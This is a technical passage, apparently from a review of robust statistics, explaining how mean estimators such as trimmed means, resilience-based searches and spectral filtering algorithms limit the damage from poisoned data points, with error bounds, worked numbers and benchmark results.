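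We can see why by reflecting the distributions. Suppose P is symmetric about 0, Q is symmetric about δ, and the TV distance between them is at most τ. Reflecting P about 0 leaves it unchanged. Reflecting P about δ changes it by at most 2τ, because P is within τ of Q, and Q is unchanged by that reflection. Reflecting about 0 and then about δ is the same as shifting by 2δ, so shifting P by 2δ changes it by at most 2τ. Repeating this m times shifts P by 2mδ and changes it by at most 2mτ. If m is about 1/(4τ), P and its shifted copy still have at least half their probability in common. If P has a standard deviation of 1, Chebyshev's inequality then implies that the total shift is at most 4. The centres can therefore be at most about 8τ apart, however heavy the tails are.

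In the example with points at 10 and −10, neither candidate for the clean distribution is symmetric. A statistician who could assume the clean distribution is symmetric would reject both and conclude that the mean is close to 0.

Knowing the shape of the noise helps as much as knowing that it is symmetric, even if it is lopsided. The statistician can simulate an independent noise value for each data point and subtract it. The clean points then have symmetric noise around the same mean, with twice the variance.

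### Resilience

The lower bounds come from removing a tail of the clean distribution and letting the adversary fill it in, and the matching upper bounds come from limiting how far such a removal can move the mean. Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, call a set of points resilient if deleting any fraction of the points, up to a given size, moves the mean by at most some amount ρ. They prove that if the clean points are resilient, a statistician can recover their mean to within 2ρ.

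Suppose 900 of 1,000 points are clean. The statistician searches for any 900 points that form a resilient set and outputs their mean. Such a set must exist, because the clean points form one. The chosen set may include up to 100 poison points, but it shares at least 800 points with the clean set. Deleting at most a ninth of either set leaves only these shared points, so their mean is within ρ of both the clean mean and the chosen set's mean. Those two means are therefore within 2ρ of each other. In general, the clean data must be resilient to losing a share ε/(1 − ε), which is one ninth at ε = 10%.

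The set chosen by this search can contain poisoned points, but only if they have little effect on its mean. If they pulled the mean far enough, deleting them would move it by more than ρ, and the set would not be resilient.

Deleting a share ε of the data shifts the mean the most when it removes a whole tail. Steinhardt and colleagues show that this shift equals ε/(1 − ε) times the average distance from the mean of the top share ε along the worst direction. The shift is 0.027 for N(0, 1) at ε = 1%, as in the truncation attack, and at most sqrt(ε/(1 − ε)) for any distribution with variance at most 1. The upper and lower bounds therefore agree up to a constant in every row of the table above.

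Zhu and colleagues extend the argument from sets of points to distributions. If two distributions are at TV distance τ, deleting a fraction τ of the mass from either one and rescaling can leave the same distribution, their normalized overlap. If both are resilient, so that this deletion moves each mean by at most ρ, their means are at most 2ρ apart, which bounds the modulus of continuity.

With a finite sample, an estimator cannot use TV to compare the data with members of the class, because any continuous distribution has a TV of 1 from a finite set of points. Instead, it can compare the probabilities that the data and each member assign to half-spaces, and choose the member that fits best. This procedure does not require knowing ε. With on the order of d/ε² points, it matches the floor for all four classes up to a constant, but this is a statistical guarantee and does not provide a fast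 algorithm.

Resilience can also hold in samples too small to estimate higher moments. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a sample's k-th moments come close to their true values in all directions only after about d^(k/2) points, which is a hundred million points for fourth moments in 10,000 dimensions. For data with identity covariance and bounded k-th moments, Zhu and colleagues reach an error of order ε^(1−1/k) + sqrt(d·log(d)/n), so only slightly more than d points are enough to make the sampling error small.

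Grouping the data by source can lower the floor. Steinhardt and colleagues consider estimating a discrete distribution from batches of k draws, where each batch is either all clean or all poison. Averages over a batch have thinner tails than single draws, so the error falls to order ε·sqrt(log(1/ε)/k). If each contributor to a dataset supplies 100 independent examples and the adversary controls a share ε of the contributors, the error is a tenth of what it would be without the grouping.

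A weaker guarantee holds even when most of the data is bad. If only a fraction α of the data is clean and that fraction is resilient, it is possible to produce a list of at most 2/α candidate means, at least one of which is close to the true mean. A candidate picked uniformly at random from the list is therefore close to the true mean with probability at least α/2.

Assumptions that are sufficient for the mean may not be sufficient for other quantities. Zhu and colleagues prove that in linear regression, sub-Gaussian inputs do not guarantee a finite floor, even if the clean outputs have no noise. If an input is nonzero in only 1% of the examples, an adversary with a few percent of the data can add examples in which that input has a completely different effect, and the statistician cannot tell which effect is real. To exclude this, Zhu and colleagues require the tails in each direction to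 be light relative to the variance in that direction. One can instead assume a limit on the size of the coefficients.

### The trimmed mean

In one dimension, the trimmed mean can be computed without searching through subsets, by discarding the εn largest and εn smallest points and averaging the rest.

There are at most εn poison points, so after the trimming, the kth-largest survivor is no larger than the kth-largest clean point, for each k. The average of the survivors is therefore at most the average of the clean points without their lowest εn members. By the same reasoning from the other end, it is at least the average of the clean points without their highest εn members. If the clean data is resilient, both of these bounds are within ρ of the clean mean, and so is the average of the survivors.

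For clean data with variance at most 1, the trimmed mean's error under additive contamination with unlimited data is at most sqrt(ε/(1 − 2ε)), or 0.101 at ε = 1%. The example with points at 10 and −10 shows that no estimator can guarantee a smaller error, so the trimmed mean attains the floor for this class exactly.

The trimmed mean does worse than the median on Gaussian data. If the adversary puts all its points at 1,000, trimming removes them, but it also removes about 1% of the clean points from the lower tail. The resulting error is 0.027, compared with 0.0127 for the median in its worst case. On skewed data, the trimmed mean is usually better. For exponential data with mean 1 and ε = 1%, its error is at most 0.047, while the median is off by 0.31 even without poison.

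In d dimensions, the slow method that combines estimates along many directions can use the trimmed mean instead of the median. According to Diakonikolas and Kane, its error is then of the optimal order for both sub-Gaussian data and data with bounded covariance.

Peng and colleagues also use trimmed means to match their lower bound for heavy-tailed data. Their estimator compares candidate means in pairs. It projects the data onto the line between the two candidates, then takes the trimmed mean of the projections if the candidates are close together or the median if they are far apart. The estimator can use prior knowledge of the mean but is not computationally efficient. For example, if at most 10 of 10,000 coordinates of the mean are nonzero and there are a million points, the sampling error is about 0.008, ignoring constants. At ε = 1%, the contamination error is still about 0.1 for heavy-tailed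 noise in general and 0.01 for symmetric noise.

### What each assumption costs

The following figures, in standard deviations, give a sense of scale.

| Contamination fraction ε | Floor for an exact Gaussian | Contribution of the top ε of a Gaussian to its mean | Contribution of the top ε of an exponential to its mean, above the average | sqrt(ε), for bounded covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.176 | 0.230 | 0.316 |
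| 0.01 | 0.0127 | 0.0267 | 0.0461 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.00125 | 0.0034 | 0.0069 | 0.032 |

The Gaussian column gives the exact minimax floor for additive contamination in one dimension. The two columns of tail contributions show roughly how far an adversary can move the mean by hiding or imitating a tail. For bounded covariance, sqrt(ε) is slightly below the exact floor.

The logarithm in the error floor for sub-Gaussian data matters little in practice. It raises the error by a factor of about two at ε = 1%, a little under three at ε = 0.1%, and only about four at one poison point in a million.

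Heavy tails raise the floor much more, and the relative increase grows as the contamination gets smaller. At ε = 0.1%, sqrt(ε) is 25 times the Gaussian floor. Suppose a defender with a million points wants to keep the error caused by poison below a hundredth of a standard deviation. The defender can tolerate about 8,000 poison points if the clean data is exactly Gaussian, but only about 100 if the sole assumption is bounded variance.

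### Can a defender check the assumption?

A defender usually has only the poisoned data, and no test on that data can confirm that the clean data is Gaussian. In the truncation attack, the contaminated data is exactly N(0, 1), so it passes any valid test of normality as often as genuine Gaussian data would. A defender who trusted the test would use the median, obtain 0 and claim an error of at most 0.0127, less than half the actual error of 0.027. No test can confirm symmetry either, since the contaminated data in this attack is symmetric and the clean data is not. To rely on the lower floors for Gaussian or symmetric data, a defender therefore needs to know from some other source that the clean data is Gaussian or symmetric.

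A limit on the tails is easier to check if the adversary can only add points. All the clean points are still in the dataset, so any region's probability under the clean distribution is at most 1/(1 − ε) times its probability under the contaminated one. If the observed tails are light, the clean tails must be light too. The clean variance in any direction is also at most 1/(1 − ε) times the observed variance. The adversary can make the data fail such a check by adding outliers, but it cannot make heavy-tailed clean data pass. With n points, the check cannot detect tail events with probability much below 1/n.

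If the adversary can replace points, even this check fails. Whatever the observed data looks like, the adversary might have removed a share ε of clean points that were arbitrarily far away. The observed data alone therefore puts no limit on the error, and any limit on the tails must come from outside the data.

An assumption about the clean data could come from knowledge of how the data arises. Pixel values, for example, may have to lie between 0 and 1. However, Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the diameter of a d-dimensional cube grows as sqrt(d), so an argument based only on the range of the data gives an error bound of order ε·sqrt(d).

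A small sample of trusted points would help too. Out of 500 draws from N(0, 1), about five should lie above 2.33, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. In one dimension, 500 trusted points would usually be enough to notice that the clean distribution in the truncation attack has no right tail. Checking the top 0.1% in the same way would take about 5,000 points.

The defender may also need to know ε and the scale of the clean data. The trimmed mean needs a value for ε, and it is safer to guess too high than too low. If the true contamination is 1%, trimming 2% from each end keeps the error within the bound for 2% contamination, while trimming 0.5% leaves poisoned points in the average, possibly very far from the clean data. Peng and colleagues' estimator needs an upper bound on the variance, and they leave the case of unknown σ and ε to future work.

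## How filtering algorithms find harmful points

The Tukey median and the search for a resilient subset keep the error near the floor in any dimension, but both take exponential time. The 2016 paper by Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues introduced a much faster method called filtering. A filter searches for a direction in which the data varies more than clean data should. It removes extreme points along that direction, without determining whether each one is poison, and repeats until no such direction remains.

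Filtering works because poison that moves the mean must also raise the variance. Suppose the poison, a share ε of the data, moves the sample mean by δ in the direction of a unit vector v. The poison points must then lie an average of δ/ε from the true mean along v. Their average squared distance is at least (δ/ε)², so they add about ε·(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε or more to the variance along v. If the clean variance is 1 and ε = 1%, a shift of 0.1 roughly doubles the variance or raises it further.

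Take Gaussian data in d = 1,000 dimensions with ε = 5%, and suppose the adversary puts all its points at a distance r from the true mean in one direction. With unlimited data, the mean shifts by 0.05·r and the variance in that direction becomes

(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)·r² = 0.95 + 0.0475·r².

A cluster of poison at distance r = sqrt(d), about 31.6, from the true mean shifts the estimated mean by 1.58, and a distance check cannot remove it. A filter can detect it, because the variance in the cluster's direction rises to about 48 while staying near 1 in every other direction. A cluster at r = 2.45, where the sub-Gaussian tail bound exp(−r²/2) equals ε, raises the variance to only about 1.23, which a filter tolerates. The filter therefore leaves an error of 0.12, about twice the Gaussian floor of 0.066 at ε = 5%.

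### Stability and the variance certificate

A guarantee needs the clean points to have a predictable mean and variance even after an adversary has deleted some of them. Diakonikolas and Kane call the condition stability. A set S of clean points is (ε, δ)-stable, for some δ ≥ ε, if the following hold for every unit vector v and every subset S′ that contains at least a share 1 − ε of S:

- the average of v·(x − μ) over S′ is between −δ and δ;
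- the average of (v·(x − μ))² over S′ is within δ²/ε of 1.

The first condition is resilience, and the second is its equivalent for the variance. The tolerance δ²/ε equals the variance that poison adds when it shifts the mean by δ, so a shift of that size can be indistinguishable from variation in the clean data.

For sub-Gaussian data with identity covariance, a sample of order d/ε² points is stable with high probability, with δ of order ε·sqrt(log 1/ε). Removing the ε fraction of points in one tail shifts the mean by that order, and removing both tails lowers the average square by order ε·log(1/ε), which is δ²/ε. If we assume only that the clean distribution has variance at most 1 in every direction, about d/ε points are enough, up to logarithmic factors, with δ of order sqrt(ε). In both cases, δ has the same order as the error floor for the class.

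The certificate is an upper bound on the top eigenvalue of the corrupted sample's covariance matrix. This eigenvalue is the sample's largest variance in any direction, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction. If the clean sample is (ε, δ)-stable and the top eigenvalue is at most 1 + λ, then the corrupted sample's mean is within O(δ + sqrt(ελ)) of the true mean μ.

To prove this, let a share 1 − ε of the corrupted sample be clean points with mean m, and let the rest be poison with mean m + D·v, where v is a unit vector and D is the distance between the two means. The variance of the whole sample along v is

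(1 − ε)·(variance of the clean points) + ε·(variance of the poison) + ε(1 − ε)·D².

This total is at most 1 + λ. By stability, the average squared distance of the clean points from μ along v is at least 1 − δ²/ε. Their own mean is within δ of μ, so their variance is at least 1 − δ²/ε − δ². The variance of the poison is at least zero. Therefore

ε(1 − ε)·D² ≤ λ + ε + δ²/ε + δ² ≤ λ + 3δ²/ε,

where the last step uses ε ≤ δ. Since ε is below one half, (εD)² is at most 2ελ + 6δ². The mean of the corrupted sample is m + εD·v, and m is within δ of μ, so the error is at most

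δ + εD ≤ 3.5·δ + 1.5·sqrt(ελ).

The statistician can compute the top eigenvalue from the corrupted data without knowing which points are clean. Stability is a property of the clean sample, so the statistician still has to assume it.

A small top eigenvalue guarantees an accurate mean, but the mean can also be accurate when the top eigenvalue is large. For example, an adversary could put half its points at +31.6 and half at −31.6 along the same line, which would raise the variance to about 51 without moving the mean. A filter would remove these harmless points too, with little harm to the estimate.

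Some subset of the data always passes the test, because the covariance of the clean points that the adversary left in place has a top eigenvalue of at most 1 + δ²/ε, for which the certificate gives an error of order δ. The algorithm must find this subset, or one nearly as good, without searching through every subset.

### The algorithm step by step

A filter repeats the following steps:

1. Compute the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points.
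2. Find the top eigenvalue and its eigenvector v.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a threshold, return the mean and stop.
4. Otherwise, project every point onto v and measure how far each projection lies from the centre.
5. Remove points that lie too far out, and go back to step 1.

There are two main ways to carry out the last step. The first compares the projections with the tail that clean data should have. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues, 2018) searches for a distance T beyond which there are too many points. For data with Gaussian tails, "too many" means a share larger than 8·exp(−T²/2) plus a small term of order ε/T². The filter then removes every point whose distance from the centre is more than T plus a slack of 3·sqrt(ε(s − 1)), where s is the top eigenvalue. The slack allows for error in the centre and has the same form as the bound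 in the certificate.

In the example with the poison at 31.6, the contaminated mean is shifted 1.58 toward the poison, which leaves the poison 30 away from it. The slack is 4.6, so at T = 4 the rule permits about 0.5% of the points to lie more than 8.6 from the centre. Because 5% do, the filter removes them all. A clean point would have to lie about seven standard deviations from the true mean to be removed too, so in practice the filter removes no clean points and stops after one round.

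A suitable T exists whenever the top eigenvalue is well above its clean level, because if the tail of the data were thin enough at every distance, the poisoned points could not contribute enough squared distance to produce the excess variance.

The second way is to remove each point with probability proportional to its squared distance from the centre along v. The filter always removes the furthest point, and it removes a point half as far out with probability one quarter. In the same example with 10,000 points, each of the 500 poison points has a squared distance of about 902, and the 9,500 clean points average 3.5, so the filter removes all the poison and, on average, about 37 clean points.

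It helps to discard extremely distant points before filtering. The filter sets each point's removal probability relative to the furthest point, so a few points at a distance of a billion would take up several rounds in which it removed almost nothing else.

### Why more poison than clean points goes

A filter inevitably removes some clean points, so the analysis has to show that it removes at least as many poisoned points. Diakonikolas and Kane trace the idea of removing outliers along the top eigenvector to earlier work on learning linear separators from noisy data. The earlier method removed no clean points, so its error grew logarithmically with the dimension.

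The tail rule picks a cutoff distance beyond which there are several times as many points as the clean tail bound allows, so at least two thirds of the points it removes are poison. Since there are at most εn poison points, the filter removes at most εn/2 clean points over the whole run. This guarantee requires knowing how fast the clean tails fall, and the clean sample must obey that tail bound in every direction.

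If we only know that the clean variance is bounded, we have no known tail to compare the data with, so Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues remove points at random, with probability proportional to their squared distance along v. For clean data with variance at most 1, they stop when the top eigenvalue falls to 9. Above 9, the total squared distance of all the points along v is at least about four times that of the clean points, so the filter removes on average at least two poison points for every clean one. The final error is of order sqrt(ε), which is optimal for distributions with bounded variance.

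The same rule would fail if the top eigenvalue were closer to the clean variance. For example, if the clean variance is 1 and the top eigenvalue is 1.5, the clean points account for about two thirds of the total squared distance, so random removal would take out more clean points than poisoned ones.

Diakonikolas and Kane solve this by giving a score of zero to all but the εn most distant points. There are at most εn poison points, so the total score of the top εn is at least the total for the poison. The clean points among the top εn can contribute only a limited amount, because stability implies that deleting them changes the average square by at most about 2δ²/ε. For Gaussian data at ε = 5%, the most extreme 5% of clean points along any line account for 28% of the variance. Once the poison adds clearly more variance than this, it accounts for most of the remaining score. The resulting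 filter needs only stability, not a separate tail bound, and reaches an error of order δ.

Random removal can still delete too many clean points by chance. This risk can be bounded by counting the clean points that are missing plus the poison points that are present. Under replacement contamination, this count starts at no more than 2εn, and on average it does not rise in any round. Because it also cannot be negative, the chance that it ever reaches 6εn is at most one third. Otherwise, the filter keeps at least a 1 − 6ε fraction of the clean points, and the certificate applies to what remains. The clean sample therefore has to be stable for 6ε rather than ε, which increases the error by only a constant factor.

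### Deterministic, randomised and reweighting filters

A filter can remove points with probabilities proportional to their scores by drawing one random threshold and removing every point that scores above it, or by drawing separately for each point. Both methods make the same expected number of errors, but results vary more with a single threshold, so unusually good and unusually bad outcomes are both more likely. With separate draws, the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of poison points.

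A reweighting filter is deterministic. It gives every point a weight between 0 and 1, computes weighted means and covariances, and lowers each weight in proportion to the point's score. The weighted version of the error count then never rises. However, a step may reduce only one weight to zero, so the filter can need as many as εn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that randomised filters usually finished in a small constant number of rounds on real datasets with planted outliers. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025), which uses the filter to combine model updates from participants who may be hostile, describes a randomised version for ε below 1/12 that stops within 2εn rounds.

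The 2016 paper also gave a convex programming method, which searches for weights, none larger than 1/((1 − ε)n), that make the top eigenvalue of the weighted covariance small. The problem is not quite convex, because the weighted variance depends on the weighted mean, which moves with the weights. But with the centre fixed at the current weighted mean, the average squared distance along v is linear in the weights. It equals 1 + λ for the current weights and is smaller for the ideal weights, which are equal on the surviving clean points and zero on the poison. This inequality rules out half of the search space, and the ellipsoid algorithm narrows down the rest in polynomial time. The error is of order δ under stability alone, but the ellipsoid algorithm is slow in practice.

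Lai, Rao and Vempala's method, also from 2016, uses the certificate differently. After the method crudely removes distant points, the variances over all d directions add up to only slightly more than d, so the half of the directions with the smallest variances must all have variances close to 1 or below it. The sample mean is reliable in those directions, so the method keeps it there and repeats the procedure in the other half until one or two dimensions remain. Its error has an extra factor of sqrt(log d), which is about 2.6 at d = 1,000.

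Filtering also helps with tasks other than estimating a mean. *Robust regression with covariate filtering* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2021) filters the inputs of a linear regression and then applies classical robust regression methods, which can otherwise fail when the inputs are corrupt. With Gaussian inputs, the contamination term in the error is again of order ε·sqrt(log 1/ε). To estimate means with few nonzero coordinates, *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation* (2026) builds on the rule of scoring only the most distant points, followed by random removal.

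### How much data a filter needs

The 2016 analysis of the filter called for far more data than necessary because it required the clean sample to satisfy strict tail bounds at every distance. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues noticed that a weaker condition is enough. If poison raises the variance noticeably, then at some distance T the poison beyond T must make up roughly ε/T² of the data. The clean sample only needs to have a smaller fraction than that beyond T. This reduces the requirement to about d/ε² points for sub-Gaussian data and d/ε for bounded covariance, up to logarithmic factors. At d = 1,000 and ε = 5%, that is 400,000 and 20,000 points.

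With less data, sampling noise alone raises the top eigenvalue. A clean Gaussian sample has variance close to 1 in any one direction, but the top eigenvalue is the largest variance over all directions and is typically near (1 + sqrt(d/n))². With n = 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, that is 1.73. The poison at 2.45 raises the variance in its direction to only 1.23, so it would not show up in the top eigenvalue of such a sample.

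A threshold that ignores how sample size affects the top eigenvalue can make the filter fail. Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, point out that the code released with the first experiments stops filtering only when the top eigenvalue falls below 1 + 3ε·log(1/ε), which is 1.45 at ε = 5%. In 1,000 dimensions, a clean sample needs about 24,000 points to get below 1.45. A clean sample of 10,000 points therefore fails the test, and the filter starts deleting clean data. Deletion makes the problem worse, because the top eigenvalue of a clean sample rises as the number of points falls.

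Anderson and Phillips replace the threshold with

(1 + sqrt(d/n) + t/sqrt(n))²,

and set t = 10, so that a clean Gaussian sample almost never exceeds it. In the example with 10,000 points, this gives about 2.0. A cluster in a direction chosen before the adversary sees the data could then lie up to 4.7 standard deviations out without triggering the filter, and would shift the mean by up to 0.24. This is less than the sampling error, which is already 0.32 at that sample size.

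### Running time

Each round of a basic filter takes little compute, since it needs only a top eigenvector and one pass over the projections. But the number of rounds can grow with the dimension, because an adversary can spread its points over many directions and each round filters along only one. Suppose the adversary splits its 5% into ten clusters, each at distance 31.6 in a different direction. Each cluster raises the variance in its direction to about 6, and the filter may have to remove them one by one.

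Cheng (2018), in *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time*, gave the first algorithm whose running time is nearly proportional to nd, the size of the dataset, when ε is a constant. Earlier algorithms with comparable error took at least about nd². But the running time of Cheng's algorithm also grows as a power of 1/ε. Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019), in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, put the best earlier bound at the smaller of nd/ε⁶ and nd². At ε = 5%, 1/ε⁶ is 64 million, so ignoring constants, nd/ε⁶ is smaller only above 64 million dimensions. Dong and colleagues removed the dependence on ε, up to logarithmic factors, by using a score that combines all the high-variance directions at once.

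Memory can be a limit too. Earlier methods kept the whole dataset in memory, which took space of at least order d². *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives an algorithm that reads each point once and stores only about d numbers, up to logarithmic factors. It stores the filters rather than the surviving points, and applies them to new points as they arrive. This works only because it needs few filters, a number that grows with the logarithm of d and 1/ε. It also needs a larger sample, of about d²/ε² points for sub-Gaussian data. At d = 1,000 and ε = 5%, that is 400 million points, a thousand times more than the d/ε² of an ordinary filter.

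### The first experiments

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues first published their experiments in 2017 and described them as the first to compare the various robust estimators in high dimension. They drew clean points from a Gaussian with identity covariance in 100 to 400 dimensions, with ε = 10% and n = 10d/ε², or 100,000 to 400,000 points. They spread half of the poison over the corners of a cube beside the true mean and placed the other half near one corner, with large deviations in one or two coordinates. By direct calculation, this poison shifts the sample mean by about 0.8 in 100 dimensions and 1.5 in 400.

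The errors of the sample mean, the geometric median, simple pruning and a method based on random subsamples all grew with the dimension. Lai, Rao and Vempala's method did much better, and the filter did best. Its error was almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone.

Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the constants and logarithms in their guarantees are often small or absent. But the error floor at ε = 10% is 0.140, and the filter came so close to the clean mean only because the poison in these tests was far enough out to detect.

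In a second experiment, on covariance estimation, the filter looked for unusual fourth moments instead of unusual variances. With ε = 5% and 10 to 100 dimensions, the filter's error exceeded that of the clean sample covariance by about 0.0001 in the higher dimensions. The excess for Lai, Rao and Vempala's method was between 0.1 and 2.

The third experiment used real genetic data. An earlier study had plotted the genomes of about 1,400 Europeans along their two main directions of variation, coloured each person by country of origin, and found that the plot roughly reproduced a map of Europe. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues took a 20-dimensional version of the data, rotated it at random and added artificial points. Simple pruning left the map badly distorted, while the filter mostly restored it. Of the alternatives, only Lai, Rao and Vempala's method also gave a recognisable map, though it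 was somewhat more stretched. The researchers compared the maps by eye because nobody knows the true covariance of the clean data.

The filter also removed data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset contained only four people from Turkey, and a filter treats a group that small and distinct as poison. This is a drawback for a defender who wants to keep rare but genuine data.

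The tested filter differed slightly from the one in the proofs. A direct implementation often removed no outliers because its constants were too conservative. Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues therefore centred the projections at their median and adjusted the tail bound by trial and error until the filter removed between ε/2 and 3ε/2 of the data. Centring at the median requires a roughly symmetric clean distribution, and adjusting the tail bound requires a good estimate of ε. The original guarantee doesn't cover either change.

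### Later benchmarks

Anderson and Phillips tested many methods in 2025 on samples that are small relative to the dimension. The following results are averages over five runs on Gaussian data in 500 dimensions with 10% poison.

| Method | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 | Seconds, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 2.47 | 2.74 | under 0.001 |
| Filter, original threshold | 13.49 | 17.06 | 0.48 |
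| Filter, corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 | 0.20 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, original threshold | 20.81 | 20.88 | 2.70 |
| Quantum entropy scoring, corrected threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 | 0.71 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala's method | 1.14 | 1.76 | 0.81 |

With the original threshold, both filters did far worse than the plain sample mean. The threshold was 1.69, but a clean sample with n = d has a top eigenvalue near 4, so the filters kept deleting points until almost none were left. An error of 20.8 is close to a single clean point's typical distance from the mean, which is sqrt(500), or 22.4. With the corrected threshold, the errors are about equal to the sampling error of the clean points, which is 1.05 for n = 500 and 1.67 for n = 200.

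The filter did much worse on real data. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences that use the word "field" for a piece of land and 400 that use it for a branch of study. They used four language models, including BERT and T5, to turn each occurrence of the word into a vector of 384 to 768 numbers. The task was to estimate the mean vector for the first meaning from a sample contaminated with vectors for the second. Even with the corrected threshold, the basic filter failed badly on vectors from all four models. It also did worse than the sample mean when there was no contamination.

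Anderson and Phillips attribute this to the filter requiring a known clean covariance. They rescaled the vectors so that the average variance was 1, but the variance could still differ between directions. If the clean data varies more in some directions than the threshold allows, a filter will treat those directions as poisoned and remove the points in their tails.

Quantum entropy scoring nearly matched the clean mean on the same data, but only when an extra rule stopped it after it had removed a fraction 2ε of the points. Without that rule, it too became worse than the sample mean. The same rule hardly helped the basic filter. The results were similar when the clean data were image vectors for cats and the contamination was image vectors for dogs.

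A defender who doesn't know the covariance could estimate it first, but *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity* (2026), which adapts the filter to averaging gradients, argues that this is a harder statistical problem than estimating the mean, and that it is unclear how errors in the covariance carry over to the mean. A defender who knows only an upper limit on the variance can still use the version of the filter for bounded covariance, but its error is larger, of order sqrt(ε) times the largest standard deviation.

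## Why efficient algorithms lose a logarithm on Gaussian data

For the mean of an exactly Gaussian distribution, the error floor is of order ε, and the Tukey median reaches that order in exponential time. The standard filter runs in polynomial time, but its error is of order ε·sqrt(log 1/ε), roughly twice the floor at ε = 1%. No method that relies only on light tails can improve on this order, because it is the floor for sub-Gaussian data in general. A fast algorithm can reach order ε by using the additional structure of Gaussian data if the adversary can only add points, but there is strong evidence that none can if the adversary can also delete them.

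### Why one direction is not enough

A filter that projects the data onto a single line can safely remove points only where poison outnumbers clean data. The share of clean Gaussian points more than t standard deviations from the mean is roughly exp(−t²/2), which falls to ε, the adversary's share of the data, at t = sqrt(2·log(1/ε)), or 3.03 for ε = 1%. A cutoff much closer to the mean would remove more clean points than poison. At two standard deviations, for example, it would remove almost 5% of the clean points, about five times the adversary's whole share.

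The adversary can therefore leave its points about sqrt(log(1/ε)) standard deviations from the mean, where they add order ε·log(1/ε) to the variance. The filter's certificate bounds the error at order sqrt(ελ) when the excess variance is λ, so it guarantees an error of order ε only if λ is of order ε. To keep λ that small, the filter would have to detect poisoned points that are only a constant number of standard deviations from the mean, and along a single direction such points look like ordinary data.

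### Testing many directions together

A 2017 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues on learning a Gaussian solves this for additive contamination by testing many orthogonal directions together. A clean point may well lie far from the mean in one direction, but it is very unlikely to do so in many at once.

If we project a clean point onto k orthogonal directions, its squared distance from the mean averages k, and the chance that this squared distance exceeds a large multiple of k falls exponentially as k grows. When k is a large enough multiple of log(1/ε), clean points beyond that distance are much rarer than poison. Poison there can then be distinguished from clean data even if it is only a constant number of standard deviations from the mean in a typical direction.

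Suppose ε = 1% and the adversary scatters its points evenly over a sphere in 20 dimensions, at a squared distance of 80 from the mean. In each of those directions, the poison is typically two standard deviations out and raises the variance only from 1 to 1.03. But all of the poison has a squared distance above 45 in those 20 dimensions, compared with 0.1% of clean points.

Poison scattered this evenly does not move the mean, but it could camouflage other points that do. If only a few directions had excess variance, the statistician could examine each of them closely. The adversary can prevent this by raising the variance in many directions, but then the joint test finds the poison. The algorithm handles both cases:

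1. Run the standard filter to get within order ε·sqrt(log 1/ε) of the mean.
2. Find the orthogonal directions in which the variance exceeds 1 + ε/β, where β is a number that the statistician chooses.
3. If there are more than a constant times β·log(1/ε) of them, project the points onto that many, remove the points that lie too far out, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, estimate the mean in those few directions by exhaustive search, and use the sample mean in all the others.

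The exhaustive search is the slow method that combines medians along many directions. It takes time exponential in the number of dimensions, but only about β·log(1/ε) dimensions are left, so the running time is a power of 1/ε. In the other directions, the low variance guarantees that the sample mean is off by at most ε/sqrt(β).

The algorithm's total error is at most about (1.77 + 1/sqrt(β))·ε, and its running time is polynomial in d and (1/ε)^β. With β = 1, the error bound is about 2.77·ε. Raising β to 100 lowers the bound to about 1.87·ε, but at ε = 1%, (1/ε)^β is 10^200. Getting close to the best constant is therefore impractical, even though the running time is polynomial for any fixed β.

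The filter in step 3 must also discard very few clean points. Removing a share ε of them from one tail would move the mean by order ε·sqrt(log 1/ε), the same shift a deleting adversary would cause. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use a progress measure that penalises each lost clean point by an extra logarithmic factor, and they set the cutoff far enough out to lose at most order ε/log(1/ε) of the clean data. At ε = 1%, ignoring constants, that share is about 0.2%. Removing it from one tail moves the mean by 0.007, compared with 0.027 for 1%.

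### Faster and sparse versions

The 2017 analysis required a sample of order d⁶/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions and ε = 1%, that is 10^22 points. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination*, reduced this to about d/ε², or ten million points. Their algorithm has an error of order ε/c and takes time of about

n·d + 1/ε^(2+c),

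again up to logarithmic factors, where c is any number between 0 and 1. In the same example, n·d is 10^10. The older algorithm takes about n·d², or 10^13, even with the improved analysis that the 2023 paper gives it.

The older algorithm is slower because it filters along a fixed set of high-variance directions in each round, and the adversary can place more poison at right angles to them. The newer algorithm draws random directions, weighted heavily towards those with high variance. If two draws are usually almost at right angles, many directions must have excess variance, and the algorithm filters along a batch of random draws together. If the draws tend to line up, a few directions dominate, so the algorithm sets one of them aside and continues in the remaining space. It sets aside only a small number of directions, which grows with a power of log(d/ε), and finally runs the older algorithm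 on those alone.

*Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar filter when at most s coordinates of the mean are nonzero. The filter reaches an error of order ε with about s²/ε² points, up to logarithmic factors. Previous efficient algorithms for this problem had an extra factor of sqrt(log 1/ε) in their error. With s = 10 nonzero coordinates out of d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, s²/ε² is a million points, while d/ε² is a hundred million.

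### What deletion adds

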